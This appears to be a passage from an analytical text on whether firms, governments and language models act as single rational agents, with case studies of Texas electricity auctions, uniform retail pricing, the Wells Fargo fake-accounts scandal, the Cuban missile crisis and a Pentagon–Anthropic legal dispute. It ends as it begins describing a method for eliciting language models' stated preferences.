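Researchers can rarely test these accounts directly, because they don't know a firm's costs. Electricity is an exception, because the efficiency of power stations and the price of fuel are largely public. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) used such data to calculate what each firm in a Texas market should have bid, and compared this with its actual bids.

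Generators in Texas sold most of their power through private contracts and scheduled it a day ahead. An hourly auction covered the last 2 to 5 per cent, to correct for events such as a hot afternoon. Each firm submitted a bid stating how much more or less it would produce at each price. The grid operator found the price at which supply met demand, and every firm that supplied extra power received that price.

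A firm with any influence on the price faces a trade-off. If it bids high, it earns more on each unit but sells fewer units, because rivals fill the gap. Subtracting the rivals' bids from total demand gives the firm's residual demand, the amount left for it to sell at each price. The best schedule satisfies

$$p - C'(S)=\frac{S-Q}{-RD'(p)}$$

where p is the price, S is the amount the firm offers, C′(S) is the cost of producing one more unit, and Q is the amount it already owes to customers under contracts. The term −RD′(p) says how many sales it loses when the price rises by a dollar.

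Suppose a firm can produce extra power at $20 per megawatt-hour, owes no power under earlier contracts, and loses 20 megawatts of sales for every dollar the price rises. Under the formula, it should offer 200 megawatts at $30 and 300 megawatts at $35. If residual demand is 1,000 megawatts minus 20 for each dollar of the price, the market settles at $35 and the firm earns $15 on each of 300 megawatt-hours, or $4,500 an hour. At $34 or $36 it would earn $4,480. If cooler weather cuts demand by 200 megawatts at every price, the market settles at $30, which is again the best price for the firm. It can therefore submit one schedule for both kinds of weather. A small firm with the same production cost that loses 200 megawatts for every dollar the price rises should offer 50 megawatts at $20.25, almost exactly its cost.

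Contracts change the calculation because a firm that owes more electricity than it has scheduled is a buyer and wants a low price. The contracts were secret, but a seller should bid above cost and a buyer below it, so Hortaçsu and Puller inferred the contracts' size from the point where a firm's bids crossed its costs. This assumes that traders know whether they are buying or selling, but not that they choose the best price.

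The comparison covers early weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003. A firm's score is the extra profit it made by bidding, as a share of the extra profit it would have made with the best schedule.

| Firm | Extra profit available per hour | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | 6% |
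| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | 45% |
| Denton Municipal Electric | $31 | 35% |

Reliant's bids followed the theory closely, but most smaller firms bid at prices that kept them from trading. Guadalupe had a unit that could adjust its output at a cost of $28. In one typical auction, it offered no extra power below $33 and would cut production and buy replacement power only if the price fell to $11. The rule "stay out unless the price is extreme" would have predicted Guadalupe's behaviour better than the assumption that it maximised profit.

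Hortaçsu and Puller calculated the benchmark from the rivals' actual bids, which a trader would not have known when bidding. They therefore also tried a simple rule that any trader could have used, which was to assume that rivals would repeat their bids from three days earlier. This rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, against $1,204 for the perfect schedule, so the firms already had nearly all the information they needed.

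Staying out could still be rational if a trading desk costs too much. One market participant estimated that even a simple one would cost $3 million, plus $1 million a year to run. This easily explains Denton's behaviour, but it explains Guadalupe's less well. At $2,240 an hour, one hour each weekday comes to about $560,000 over 250 weekdays, so two such hours a day would cover the running costs. Among firms that did their own bidding, those with more to sell came closer to the optimum. City-owned utilities did no worse than investor-owned ones, so having shareholders did not noticeably improve a firm's bids.

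Firms learned slowly, and the market was slow to weed out bad bidders. Firms' scores rose by about 10 percentage points a year, and several told the researchers that they lacked the staff to check how well they had bid. The auction was a small part of their business, so a firm could bid badly and stay profitable. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite evidence that bidding in a deregulated British electricity market came to fit the theory after three to four years. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019), a later study of Texas, drops the assumption that every firm is equally rational and lets firms differ in how far they think through their rivals' moves. It found that larger firms, and firms whose managers had more education, were more sophisticated.

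In the auctions with complete data, mostly from the first six months, producing the balancing power cost 27 per cent more than necessary. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute about a fifth of the extra cost to six firms that used their market power skilfully, and the rest to firms that mistakenly bid too little. A regulator who modelled every generator as a profit-maximiser would have looked for the problem mainly among those six.

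### One price for every shop

Small stakes cannot explain every such departure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, studied 1,365 products in 9,415 food shops belonging to 64 chains. A typical chain charged almost the same prices in all its shops, even though average local income ranged from about $23,000 in poorer areas to $42,000 in richer ones.

In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's model, the best price depends on how sharply customers react to price changes. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by 2.22 per cent, a product that costs the shop $1 should sell for $1.82. If it cuts sales by 2.81 per cent, the best price is $1.55. Differences of this size are normal within a chain, so shops with less price-sensitive customers should charge about 17 per cent more than those with the most sensitive customers. They actually charged about 0.4 per cent more. DellaVigna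 and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gives up $16.1 million a year in profit, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue.

They also followed 114 shops that moved from one chain to another. The shops' prices soon matched those of the new chain, although their neighbourhoods had not changed. Knowing who owns a shop therefore helps more in predicting its soup price than knowing who buys there. However, each chain's average price did vary with its customers' sensitivity to price, roughly as the model predicts. A profit-maximising model therefore works fairly well for a chain's general price level but badly for differences between its shops.

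Industry insiders mentioned two main explanations. Managers may simply not have changed an old practice, or they may fear that customers will resent paying more than people in the next town. The second would make uniform prices a sensible long-term policy, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect the first matters more. Uniform prices may also weaken competition. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports a Columbia Business School study of digital cameras, which found that national pricing could be more profitable for large chains, depending on their competitors. If that is also true of groceries, part of the $16.1 million is not a loss.

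### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The generators and retailers earned less than they could have, but nobody doubted what they were trying to do. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, thousands of employees opened accounts in customers' names without their permission, which the bank's own rules prohibited.

The bank's strategy was cross-selling, or persuading existing customers to take more products. As proof of success, it reported to investors the average number of products per household, which was about six by 2013. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors prepared with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, describes how this strategy became a daily quota in the branches. The leaders of the retail division, the Community Bank, set targets that they expected only half the regions to meet. Managers ranked branches against each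 other and in some areas called them several times a day. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made thirteen could earn $800.

The Community Bank division had unusual freedom. The bank's unofficial motto was "run it like you own it", and each division had its own risk and personnel staff. The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported primarily to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to the bank's chief risk officer.

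Staff met their targets in several ways. Some forged signatures or invented PINs for debit cards that customers had not ordered. In "simulated funding", an employee moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look active, then often moved it back. Some staff also replaced customers' phone numbers with false ones so that the bank's satisfaction surveys would not reach them.

Consultants later found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that staff may have opened and funded without permission between 2011 and 2015. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) puts the number of credit cards at 565,000. Together these make up the often-quoted total of 2.1 million. The count of deposit accounts is an estimate, because the consultants looked for suspicious patterns of transfers rather than asking each customer.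 The count also leaves out earlier years, although the misconduct went back to at least 2002.

### What each level knew and wanted

| Level | What they knew | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Branch staff | Which accounts were false | To meet targets and keep their jobs |
| Regional heads | That targets were out of reach and produced "junk" accounts | Some wanted lower targets, others a higher ranking |
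| Carrie Tolstedt, division head | Complaints about the targets and, by 2013, about 1,000 dismissals a year | Growing sales and control of information about her division |
| John Stumpf, chief executive | By late 2013, the same dismissal figure | More products per customer |
| The board | No warning of a serious risk before 2014, and no full dismissal figure until September 2016 | From 2015, a fuller account than managers gave them |

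Information was lost on its way up to the board. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the division had dismissed for sales misconduct. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation said that about 1 per cent of staff had been dismissed, but this figure was removed during a conference call that none of the participants says they remember. The committee was instead told of 230 dismissals from a single investigation. In September 2016 the directors learned that the total since 2011 was about 5,300.

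The 1 per cent figure reassured Tolstedt and Stumpf. Stumpf reasoned that 99 per cent of staff were behaving properly. But the figure covered only people the bank had caught in one year, in a division where more than 30 per cent of staff left annually. Matthew Raphaelson, who set the targets under Tolstedt, quoted the investor Charlie Munger's remark that high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". Raphaelson treated some cheating as a harm to be weighed against sales.

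The directors who wrote this account had an interest in it, since it places most of the knowledge below the board. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that it largely ignored the board's own part. The directors do acknowledge that audit committee papers had mentioned sales "gaming" since at least 2002, though never as a priority. Tolstedt declined an interview, and her lawyers rejected the findings (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal*). However, the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of 2020, in which the bank accepted a statement of facts, supports the directors' account of what the division's leaders knew. In 2004 an internal investigator wanted Tolstedt to know about "this growing plague", and a year later another called it "spiraling out of control".

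### Did the bank decide to open fake accounts?

"The bank decided to open fake accounts" is a better summary than Stumpf's view that a few employees had misbehaved. The misconduct occurred in many regions and lasted for over a decade, and dismissing 5,300 people did not end it. Targets that the bank's leaders chose and kept caused the misconduct.

But no executive decided that staff should forge signatures, and nobody agreed to it at a meeting. The bank trained staff not to forge them and dismissed those it caught. It also gained little from the fake accounts. Removing every suspect account and every account that had never held money would have lowered the number of products per household by at most 0.04 in any quarter. The bank automatically closed most empty accounts within three months, so they had little time to affect the figure. Poor-quality accounts cost the bank money to open and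 run. A single agent that wanted profit and knew what the branch staff knew would have stopped opening them.

A principal–agent model starts with the branch employee. Suppose a banker has to sell ten accounts a day, but customers want only six. The job is worth $20,000 to the banker. Missing the target brings a 10 per cent chance of losing it, an expected cost of $2,000. Inventing four accounts a day brings a 3 per cent chance of dismissal for fraud, an expected cost of $600. A banker who cares only about keeping the job will invent the accounts, even with no bonus. If the bank dismisses that banker, a replacement with the same priorities will do the same, because the odds haven't changed. If the bank cuts the target to six, the banker has no reason to cheat. If it instead detects more fraud, raising the chance of dismissal to 15 per cent, the expected cost of cheating rises to $3,000, and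 the banker will miss the target rather than cheat.

Head office never wants a false account in this example. The model also predicts when and where false accounts should appear, which a decision by "the bank" does not. Every January the division raised its daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January. In every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of new accounts in January than in an average month. Suspicious accounts were most common in California and Arizona, where some managers pressed staff especially hard. The share of new accounts with money in them fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012 as targets became harder to reach. By 2016 it was above 95 per cent, after the division had eased its targets and increased monitoring. Because the division did both, we can't tell which mattered more. Some customers also agree to an account and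 never use it, so an empty account is not necessarily a false one.

The simplest version of the model, in which people cheat for bonuses, fits less well. Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 records of employees who left after investigations. These employees often blamed pressure and targets but seldom mentioned bonuses. They had a motive to present themselves as victims, but the bonuses were small compared with losing a job. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo regulator punishes leaders who created culture of fear* quotes the bank's federal regulator, which described the same choice between breaking the rules and risking dismissal.

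Incentives explain the behaviour of the bank's senior executives less well. Stumpf eventually lost about $69 million in shares and past pay, which he might have kept if he had been more suspicious. He seems to have misread the evidence because he believed in a sales model that had worked for decades. Cyert and March's account is more useful here. The sales planners pursued growth, while investigators, lawyers and personnel staff dealt with misconduct one case at a time. The bank's task forces on sales integrity, set up in 2002 and 2011, mostly recommended better training and detection. As in the warehouse example, managers looked for a solution close to where the problem had appeared. They did not give up the sales targets until September 2016.

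### Holding the firm responsible

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the city of Los Angeles and two federal regulators. In 2020, according to the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, including $500 million for investors. In its agreement with prosecutors, the bank accepted that it was responsible under US law for the acts of its employees.

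This kind of responsibility does not require a unified decision. Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A bank can therefore be guilty when a teller opens false accounts to reach the branch's target, but not when a teller steals from the till. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England after the trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. By that standard, Wells Fargo knew about each false account on the day an employee opened it. This may be a reasonable way to assign liability, since otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its managers ignorant. But it is a poor way to predict what a board will do, because directors can act only on what they themselves know.

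Blaming the company makes most sense when its own arrangements produced the conduct and its leaders could have changed them. Both were true of Wells Fargo. No branch manager could abolish the national targets, and replacing individual staff had not helped. The company had a board that could carry out an order. It dropped product sales targets and moved 4,100 risk staff out of the divisions in 2016, so that they reported to a central department. If a few employees break rules that a company enforces well, penalising the company corrects much less.

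The agreement with the US Department of Justice treats the bank as one actor in some respects but not others. The agreement's obligations pass to anyone who buys the bank, and they still applied after most of the independent directors had been replaced. Nobody who speaks for the bank may contradict the agreed facts, and if someone does, the bank has five days to disown the statement. List and Pettit similarly require a group agent to keep its judgments consistent over time. But employees facing their own charges may dispute the facts, because the agreement does not assume that they share the bank's view.

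A penalty on the company falls on its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the misconduct. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), therefore also pursued executives for what each had done or failed to do. In January 2025 it fined Russ Anderson $10 million and two senior auditors a combined $8.5 million (MLex, 2025). Eight other former executives had already paid more than $43 million (OCC, 2025). A fine on the company gives its next board a reason to examine sales targets more carefully, but it changes a branch manager's choices only if the board changes the manager's targets, pay and promotions.

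## A government: the Cuban missile crisis

A company's departments can all report their results in money, but a government has no common unit for the safety of its allies, the pride of its navy and its leader's chances at the next election. Yet diplomats and historians routinely write that Moscow wanted one thing and Washington feared another. Such descriptions assume a coherent government, one whose agencies and armed forces act in line with its leaders' aims.

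The crisis of October 1962 should suit the unitary model as well as any episode, because two leaders gave it nearly all their attention. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later and spent a week in secret talks with a group of advisers called the ExCom. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October.

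### Three models of a government

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) compares three ways to explain what a government does, which Allison expanded in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In Model I, the state is a single rational actor with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of the consequences, and the analyst explains an act by finding a goal that it served well. In Model II, the government is a loose alliance of large organisations that follow standard procedures. Leaders can choose among existing routines but can seldom create new ones in time, so the best predictor of an organisation's behaviour is its recent behaviour. In Model III, officials with different jobs, ambitions and ideas of the national interest bargain with one another, and the result may be something that none of them intended.

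Allison illustrates the models with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one player is trying to win. The same moves could also come from several organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who argue over every move, one of them willing to lose the team's knight if it makes his own rook more important.

| | One rational actor | Organisations with routines | Officials who bargain |
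|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the Soviet Union place missiles in Cuba? | To reduce America's nuclear lead and protect Cuba | It had many medium-range missiles but few that could reach America from home | Officials backed the plan for different reasons |
| Why did the United States choose a blockade? | It showed resolve and left the next move to Khrushchev | The Air Force offered only a massive air strike | The advisers Kennedy trusted most united behind it |
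| Why did the missiles leave? | War would have cost more than retreat, and Kennedy offered concessions | Khrushchev was losing control of events in the field | Khrushchev's colleagues supported a retreat |

### Why the missiles went to Cuba

Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush gave the best-known Model I answer in the 1960s. They argued that a few medium-range missiles would have been enough to deter an invasion of Cuba. But the Soviet Union was also preparing sites for longer-range missiles, which were more expensive and easier to spot, so they concluded that it aimed to overcome American nuclear superiority.

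Soviet records confirm only part of this. In *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali showed that Khrushchev wanted both to improve the nuclear balance and to protect Cuba, where an American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs had failed in 1961. Horelick and Rush were mistaken to look for only one goal, because a single agent's utility function can give weight to two.

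Model II helps to explain why Khrushchev needed missiles in Cuba. Until 1960 the Soviet Ground Forces, which were preparing for a war in Europe, controlled the country's missiles. According to Allison, the Soviet Union therefore had enough medium-range missiles to destroy its European targets three times over, but was slow to build missiles that could cross an ocean. American analysts who reasoned only from Soviet goals had wrongly predicted a rapid build-up of long-range bombers in the 1950s and of intercontinental missiles a few years later.

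Model III adds little here. The idea was Khrushchev's own, and the leadership approved the plan in May 1962 despite his colleague Anastas Mikoyan's objections.

### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

The ExCom considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. In the Model I account, the blockade was the best option because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack, and Khrushchev could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. But Allison points out that an imaginative analyst can construct a rationale for almost anything a government does. If Kennedy had bombed the sites, the same analyst could have said he needed to destroy the missiles before they were ready to fire. As with Dennett's lectern, the explanation fits because the analyst already knew what had happened.

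The other two models start from the fact that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" air strike against the missiles alone. The Air Force drew on an existing plan for a general attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties against missile sites, airports, storage depots and artillery. Its manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so it assumed that some might be moved before the bombers arrived. A closer look, made only in the second week, showed that moving them would take six days.

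By then Kennedy had made his choice. General Walter Sweeney had told him that a strike would be at most 90 per cent effective. If that meant an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the 24 medium-range launchers planned for Cuba, the chance of destroying them all would be 8 per cent. In Allison's account, Sweeney's estimate helped a coalition of Kennedy's most trusted advisers win the argument. Its members were Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother.

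Allison relied on accounts in which Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise attack from the beginning. But the president had secretly recorded the meetings, and on the tapes from the first day Robert discusses an invasion and wonders whether to stage an incident as a pretext. The coalition therefore formed during the week as people changed their minds. An observer who assumed that each adviser's goals would stay as they were on 16 October would have misjudged Robert Kennedy, one of the most important advisers.

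Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, doubts that the Air Force's estimate led Kennedy to choose the blockade. Kennedy distrusted military forecasts after the Bay of Pigs, and the U-2s might have missed some missiles. He did not want to repeat Pearl Harbor with America as the attacker, and he could still order an air strike if the blockade failed. Krasner adds that the most important choice came earlier, when Kennedy ruled out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy. Only the president could make that choice, and another president might have chosen differently.

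Allison and Krasner also disagree about the timing of the discovery. Allison argues that a discovery three weeks earlier or two weeks later might have led to a different response, and blames part of the delay on a dispute between agencies. On 4 October a committee decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly it, and the successful flight took place ten days after the decision. Krasner attributes only five of those days to the dispute and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. The committee had kept U-2s away from western Cuba since 10 September because anti-aircraft missiles had appeared there and a U-2 had just been lost over China, reasons a single rational actor might also have had.

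### Why the missiles left

The blockade could not remove missiles that were already on the island. Krasner therefore treats it as a signal that Kennedy was prepared to go further. The model of two rational leaders works best for this part of the crisis. Fursenko and Naftali found that on 25 October, three days after Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev told his colleagues he was ready to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this secret.

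Allison could not take full account of this bargain, because American participants concealed it until the late 1980s. He also repeated their claim that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters out of Turkey before the crisis, but historians have found no such order. The secret promise makes Khrushchev's retreat look more like an ordinary trade. But it may not have been decisive, since Fursenko and Naftali conclude that Khrushchev had decided to accept Kennedy's public terms before he heard of the promise.

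Model III again adds little, because the other Soviet leaders went along with Khrushchev both when he sent the missiles and when he withdrew them. Model II adds a reason why he withdrew them so quickly. By 27 October, soldiers and pilots on both sides were doing dangerous things that neither leader had ordered.

### Acts that no leader ordered

Allison's example of lost control concerned the US Navy. Kennedy reportedly told it to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Allison inferred from the positions of ships that the Navy had not done so. Joseph Bouchard, who studied the naval records for *Command in Crisis* (1991), found no evidence that the Navy had defied the president. The two fleets also did not come close to a battle on 24 October, although Kennedy's advisers believed that day that Soviet ships had stopped just short of the line. Michael Dobbs showed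 in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that the leading missile ship was about 750 miles away and had turned back the day before. Later research also found better examples of lost control.

The Soviets worked hard to hide the shipments. They named the operation after a river in the far north-east of Siberia and packed winter clothing to mislead observers. Yet they built the missile sites in the open, in much the same layout as at home. Khrushchev planned to announce the missiles in November, once they were ready, but a leader who treated the Soviet government as a single agent could easily have concluded that he wanted the Americans to see them, perhaps to trade them for concessions in Berlin. Allison later attributed the lack of camouflage to routine, since nobody needed to hide missile sites inside the Soviet Union. Documents that Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok described in 2023 suggest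 that bad planning mattered too. A Soviet delegation had assured Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles, but the officers who had to build the sites found far too little cover.

On 27 October Charles Maultsby, an American pilot collecting air samples near the North Pole in a U-2, got lost and flew over the Soviet Far East. (Krasner gives the date as 22 October.) He was navigating by the stars, which the northern lights had made hard to see. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles went to escort him home. On hearing of the flight, Kennedy reportedly said that there is always somebody who doesn't get the word. If Khrushchev had assumed that every American plane was carrying out Kennedy's plan, he might have taken the flight for a last look at Soviet defences before an attack. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that such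 a plane could easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber.

That same day, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval when they could not reach their commander. This was a principal–agent problem like the one at Wells Fargo, except that the generals probably thought they were doing what Moscow would want. Even Khrushchev seems not to have known who was responsible, since he wrote to Castro the next day as if Cubans had fired the missile. Members of the ExCom thought the attack was a deliberate escalation, and most wanted to bomb an anti-aircraft site in return, but Kennedy decided to wait.

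A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the model. Suppose Kennedy believes there is a 10 per cent chance that Khrushchev has decided to fight, and that if he has, there is a 60 per cent chance of an attack on a U-2.

| If Khrushchev has not decided to fight | Chance of an attack on a U-2 | Chance, after an attack, that he has decided to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces fire almost only on his orders | 1% | 87% |
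| Local commanders may fire on their own | 20% | 25% |

The second row gives a good reason to wait for more evidence, whereas the first might lead a president to strike before the other side does.

The most dangerous misunderstanding may have involved the Soviet submarine B-59. American ships were dropping small practice charges around it to make it surface. Krasner wrote that the president did not know the Navy was doing such things, but the tapes show McNamara explaining the method to him on 24 October. Nobody in the ExCom knew that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had told Moscow what the charges meant, but Soviet submarine officers later said that the message never reached them.

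According to Vadim Orlov, who was on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have started and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him, and B-59 surfaced. Orlov gave this account decades later, and other veterans doubt that Savitsky came so close to firing. But as far as historians know, the crew could have fired the torpedo without a code from Moscow. Kennedy would then have had good reason to believe that Khrushchev had started a nuclear war. Savitsky risked making the same mistake about Kennedy by treating a few practice charges as an American decision to attack.

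Assuming that an opponent is divided can also mislead. On 26 October Khrushchev sent an emotional letter offering to remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter in a colder tone that also demanded the removal of the Jupiters. Some of Kennedy's advisers suspected that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev, but Soviet records show that both letters were his. He had decided that an invasion was less imminent than he had feared, so he asked for more. In this case it was correct to use the simplest model and treat the Soviet government as one man who had changed his mind.

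### How much a president controls

Krasner accepts that Kennedy could not fully control his forces. He compares a nation in such a crisis to a drunk on a cliff, who should stay well away from the edge. But he finds Allison much less convincing on how the government chose its policy. A president appoints the heads of departments, decides whom to listen to and can dismiss people who disagree. He also influences the departments' budgets and morale, so their aims are not independent of his. Agencies make policy on their own mainly when the president isn't paying attention.

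Allison's Model III relies on the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, meaning that officials' jobs predict their opinions. The saying works well for budgets. When the Air Force wanted the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, the Air Force secretary predictably praised it and an admiral predictably called it a bad gamble. But the saying worked badly in the ExCom, as Krasner points out. The military chiefs argued for force as expected, but the defence secretary opposed it. Sorensen and Robert Kennedy were loyal to the president rather than to any department, and some other advisers had no government post.

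Krasner also objects that Allison's approach excuses leaders. If nobody can control the government, voters have no reason to punish a president for what it does. This is a reason to dislike the theory, but it isn't evidence against it. His point about sudden change is stronger, because a model in which organisations keep doing what they did before could not have predicted Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972.

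One of Allison's own forecasts had the same weakness. At the end of the 1960s, many analysts who treated the Soviet Union as a rational actor expected it to agree to limits on missile defences. Allison thought a ban on deploying them much less likely, because a powerful Soviet organisation ran the programme and a ban would force its gradual dismantling. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended sites. Allison was partly right, because he had said that agreements would be easier if they spared powerful officials from large cuts, and the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its system around Moscow. But the rational-actor model was closer to the result. Forecasts like this one are especially useful for comparing the models, because historians cannot rerun 1962. Researchers can rerun simulations in which AI agents represent countries, which a later section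 covers.

### Separating the assumptions

The three models differ in several ways at once, so when one fails, it is hard to tell which assumption was wrong. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether multiple decision-makers share the same goals, whether decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. This gives twelve types of model. Model I, as Allison presents it, is just one of these types, with a single, perfectly rational decision-maker who has complete information.

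Bendor and Hammond consider this version much too simple, because governments are always uncertain about each other's strength and intentions. A single rational actor with incomplete information can be surprised and make mistakes, so Kennedy's failure to expect the missiles is no evidence that his government was divided. They also argue that Models II and III overlap. Both seem to involve many people with conflicting goals and limited information and reasoning ability, so it is hard to tell which model a given fact supports.

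Their scheme highlights a case that Allison's models tend to obscure, in which many people share goals but fail to coordinate. Savitsky and Khrushchev probably both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but Savitsky had no reliable news from Moscow. Better communication would remedy such a problem. But more information would not have settled the dispute between the CIA and the Air Force, because each wanted control of the U-2s.

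In 1999 Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of *Essence of Decision* that used the newly opened records. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revised edition does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

### Bargaining between unitary states

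Many scholars of war still model each state as one agent, with good reason. Zagare and Slantchev note that game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, made its earliest and most important contributions to international relations in the study of conflict between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon used it to ask why states fight at all, when both sides could avoid losing lives and money by agreeing on the likely result in advance.

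Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ. Both prefer a peaceful deal that gives A a share *x* if

$$p-c_A \;<\; x \;<\; p+c_B$$

If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. But suppose A puts its own chances at 80 per cent and B puts A's chances at 50. A then insists on at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6, so no deal satisfies both. They can't resolve the disagreement simply by telling each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. War can also break out because one side doesn't trust the other to keep a deal.

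In Fearon's model, two perfectly unified states can still go to war, so a historian need not assume that a war means either government was divided. The model also explains an important danger in 1962. Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons and some 42,000 troops. The ExCom did not know about most of these weapons and greatly underestimated the number of troops, so its members also underestimated how dangerous an invasion might be. Because Khrushchev kept the weapons secret, they could not deter Kennedy from invading.

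Bargaining theorists can also model the state as more than one actor when this helps. Some add an opposition party, whose support for a government's threat can convince a foreign leader that the threat is serious. This adds one actor instead of a whole bureaucracy, and the model still yields definite predictions.

The unitary model is less reliable for predicting whether deterrence will hold. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that nuclear peace depends less on equal numbers of weapons than on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If both can, no rational leader would strike first. Allison replied that the risk also depends on who can physically launch a weapon and what procedures they follow. The B-59 incident supports his point, because Khrushchev's fear of retaliation could not restrain a captain who thought the war had already begun.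 An observer can reasonably start with two unified states when estimating the terms of a settlement, but also needs to know who controls the weapons when estimating the risk of an accident before the settlement.

### A government that disagrees with itself in court

Some divisions within a government are intentional. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted use of the company's models by the military and its contractors. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

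The department had used two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the decision conflicts with the Californian one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse reviewed it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

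An observer who treats the US government as one agent would struggle to say whether that agent considers the designations lawful. To find out whether it may use Anthropic's models, a contractor needs to know which designation covers its work and which court's ruling applies.

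## A language model's stated preferences

Researchers can cheaply put thousands of hypothetical choices to a language model, which historians cannot do with a government. They ask the model which of two outcomes it would prefer and repeat the question for many pairs. In this research, a model "prefers" the outcome it picks more often. Its answers are coherent to the extent that a single ranking of the outcomes predicts them, including answers the researchers did not use to build the ranking.

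A language model that picks a kayak over a horse receives neither, unlike shoppers in the revealed-preference experiments, who received what they chose. Researchers therefore also need to find out whether the model's answers predict anything else it does.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) established the usual method for studying a language model's stated preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and some AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually sent each prompt ten times.

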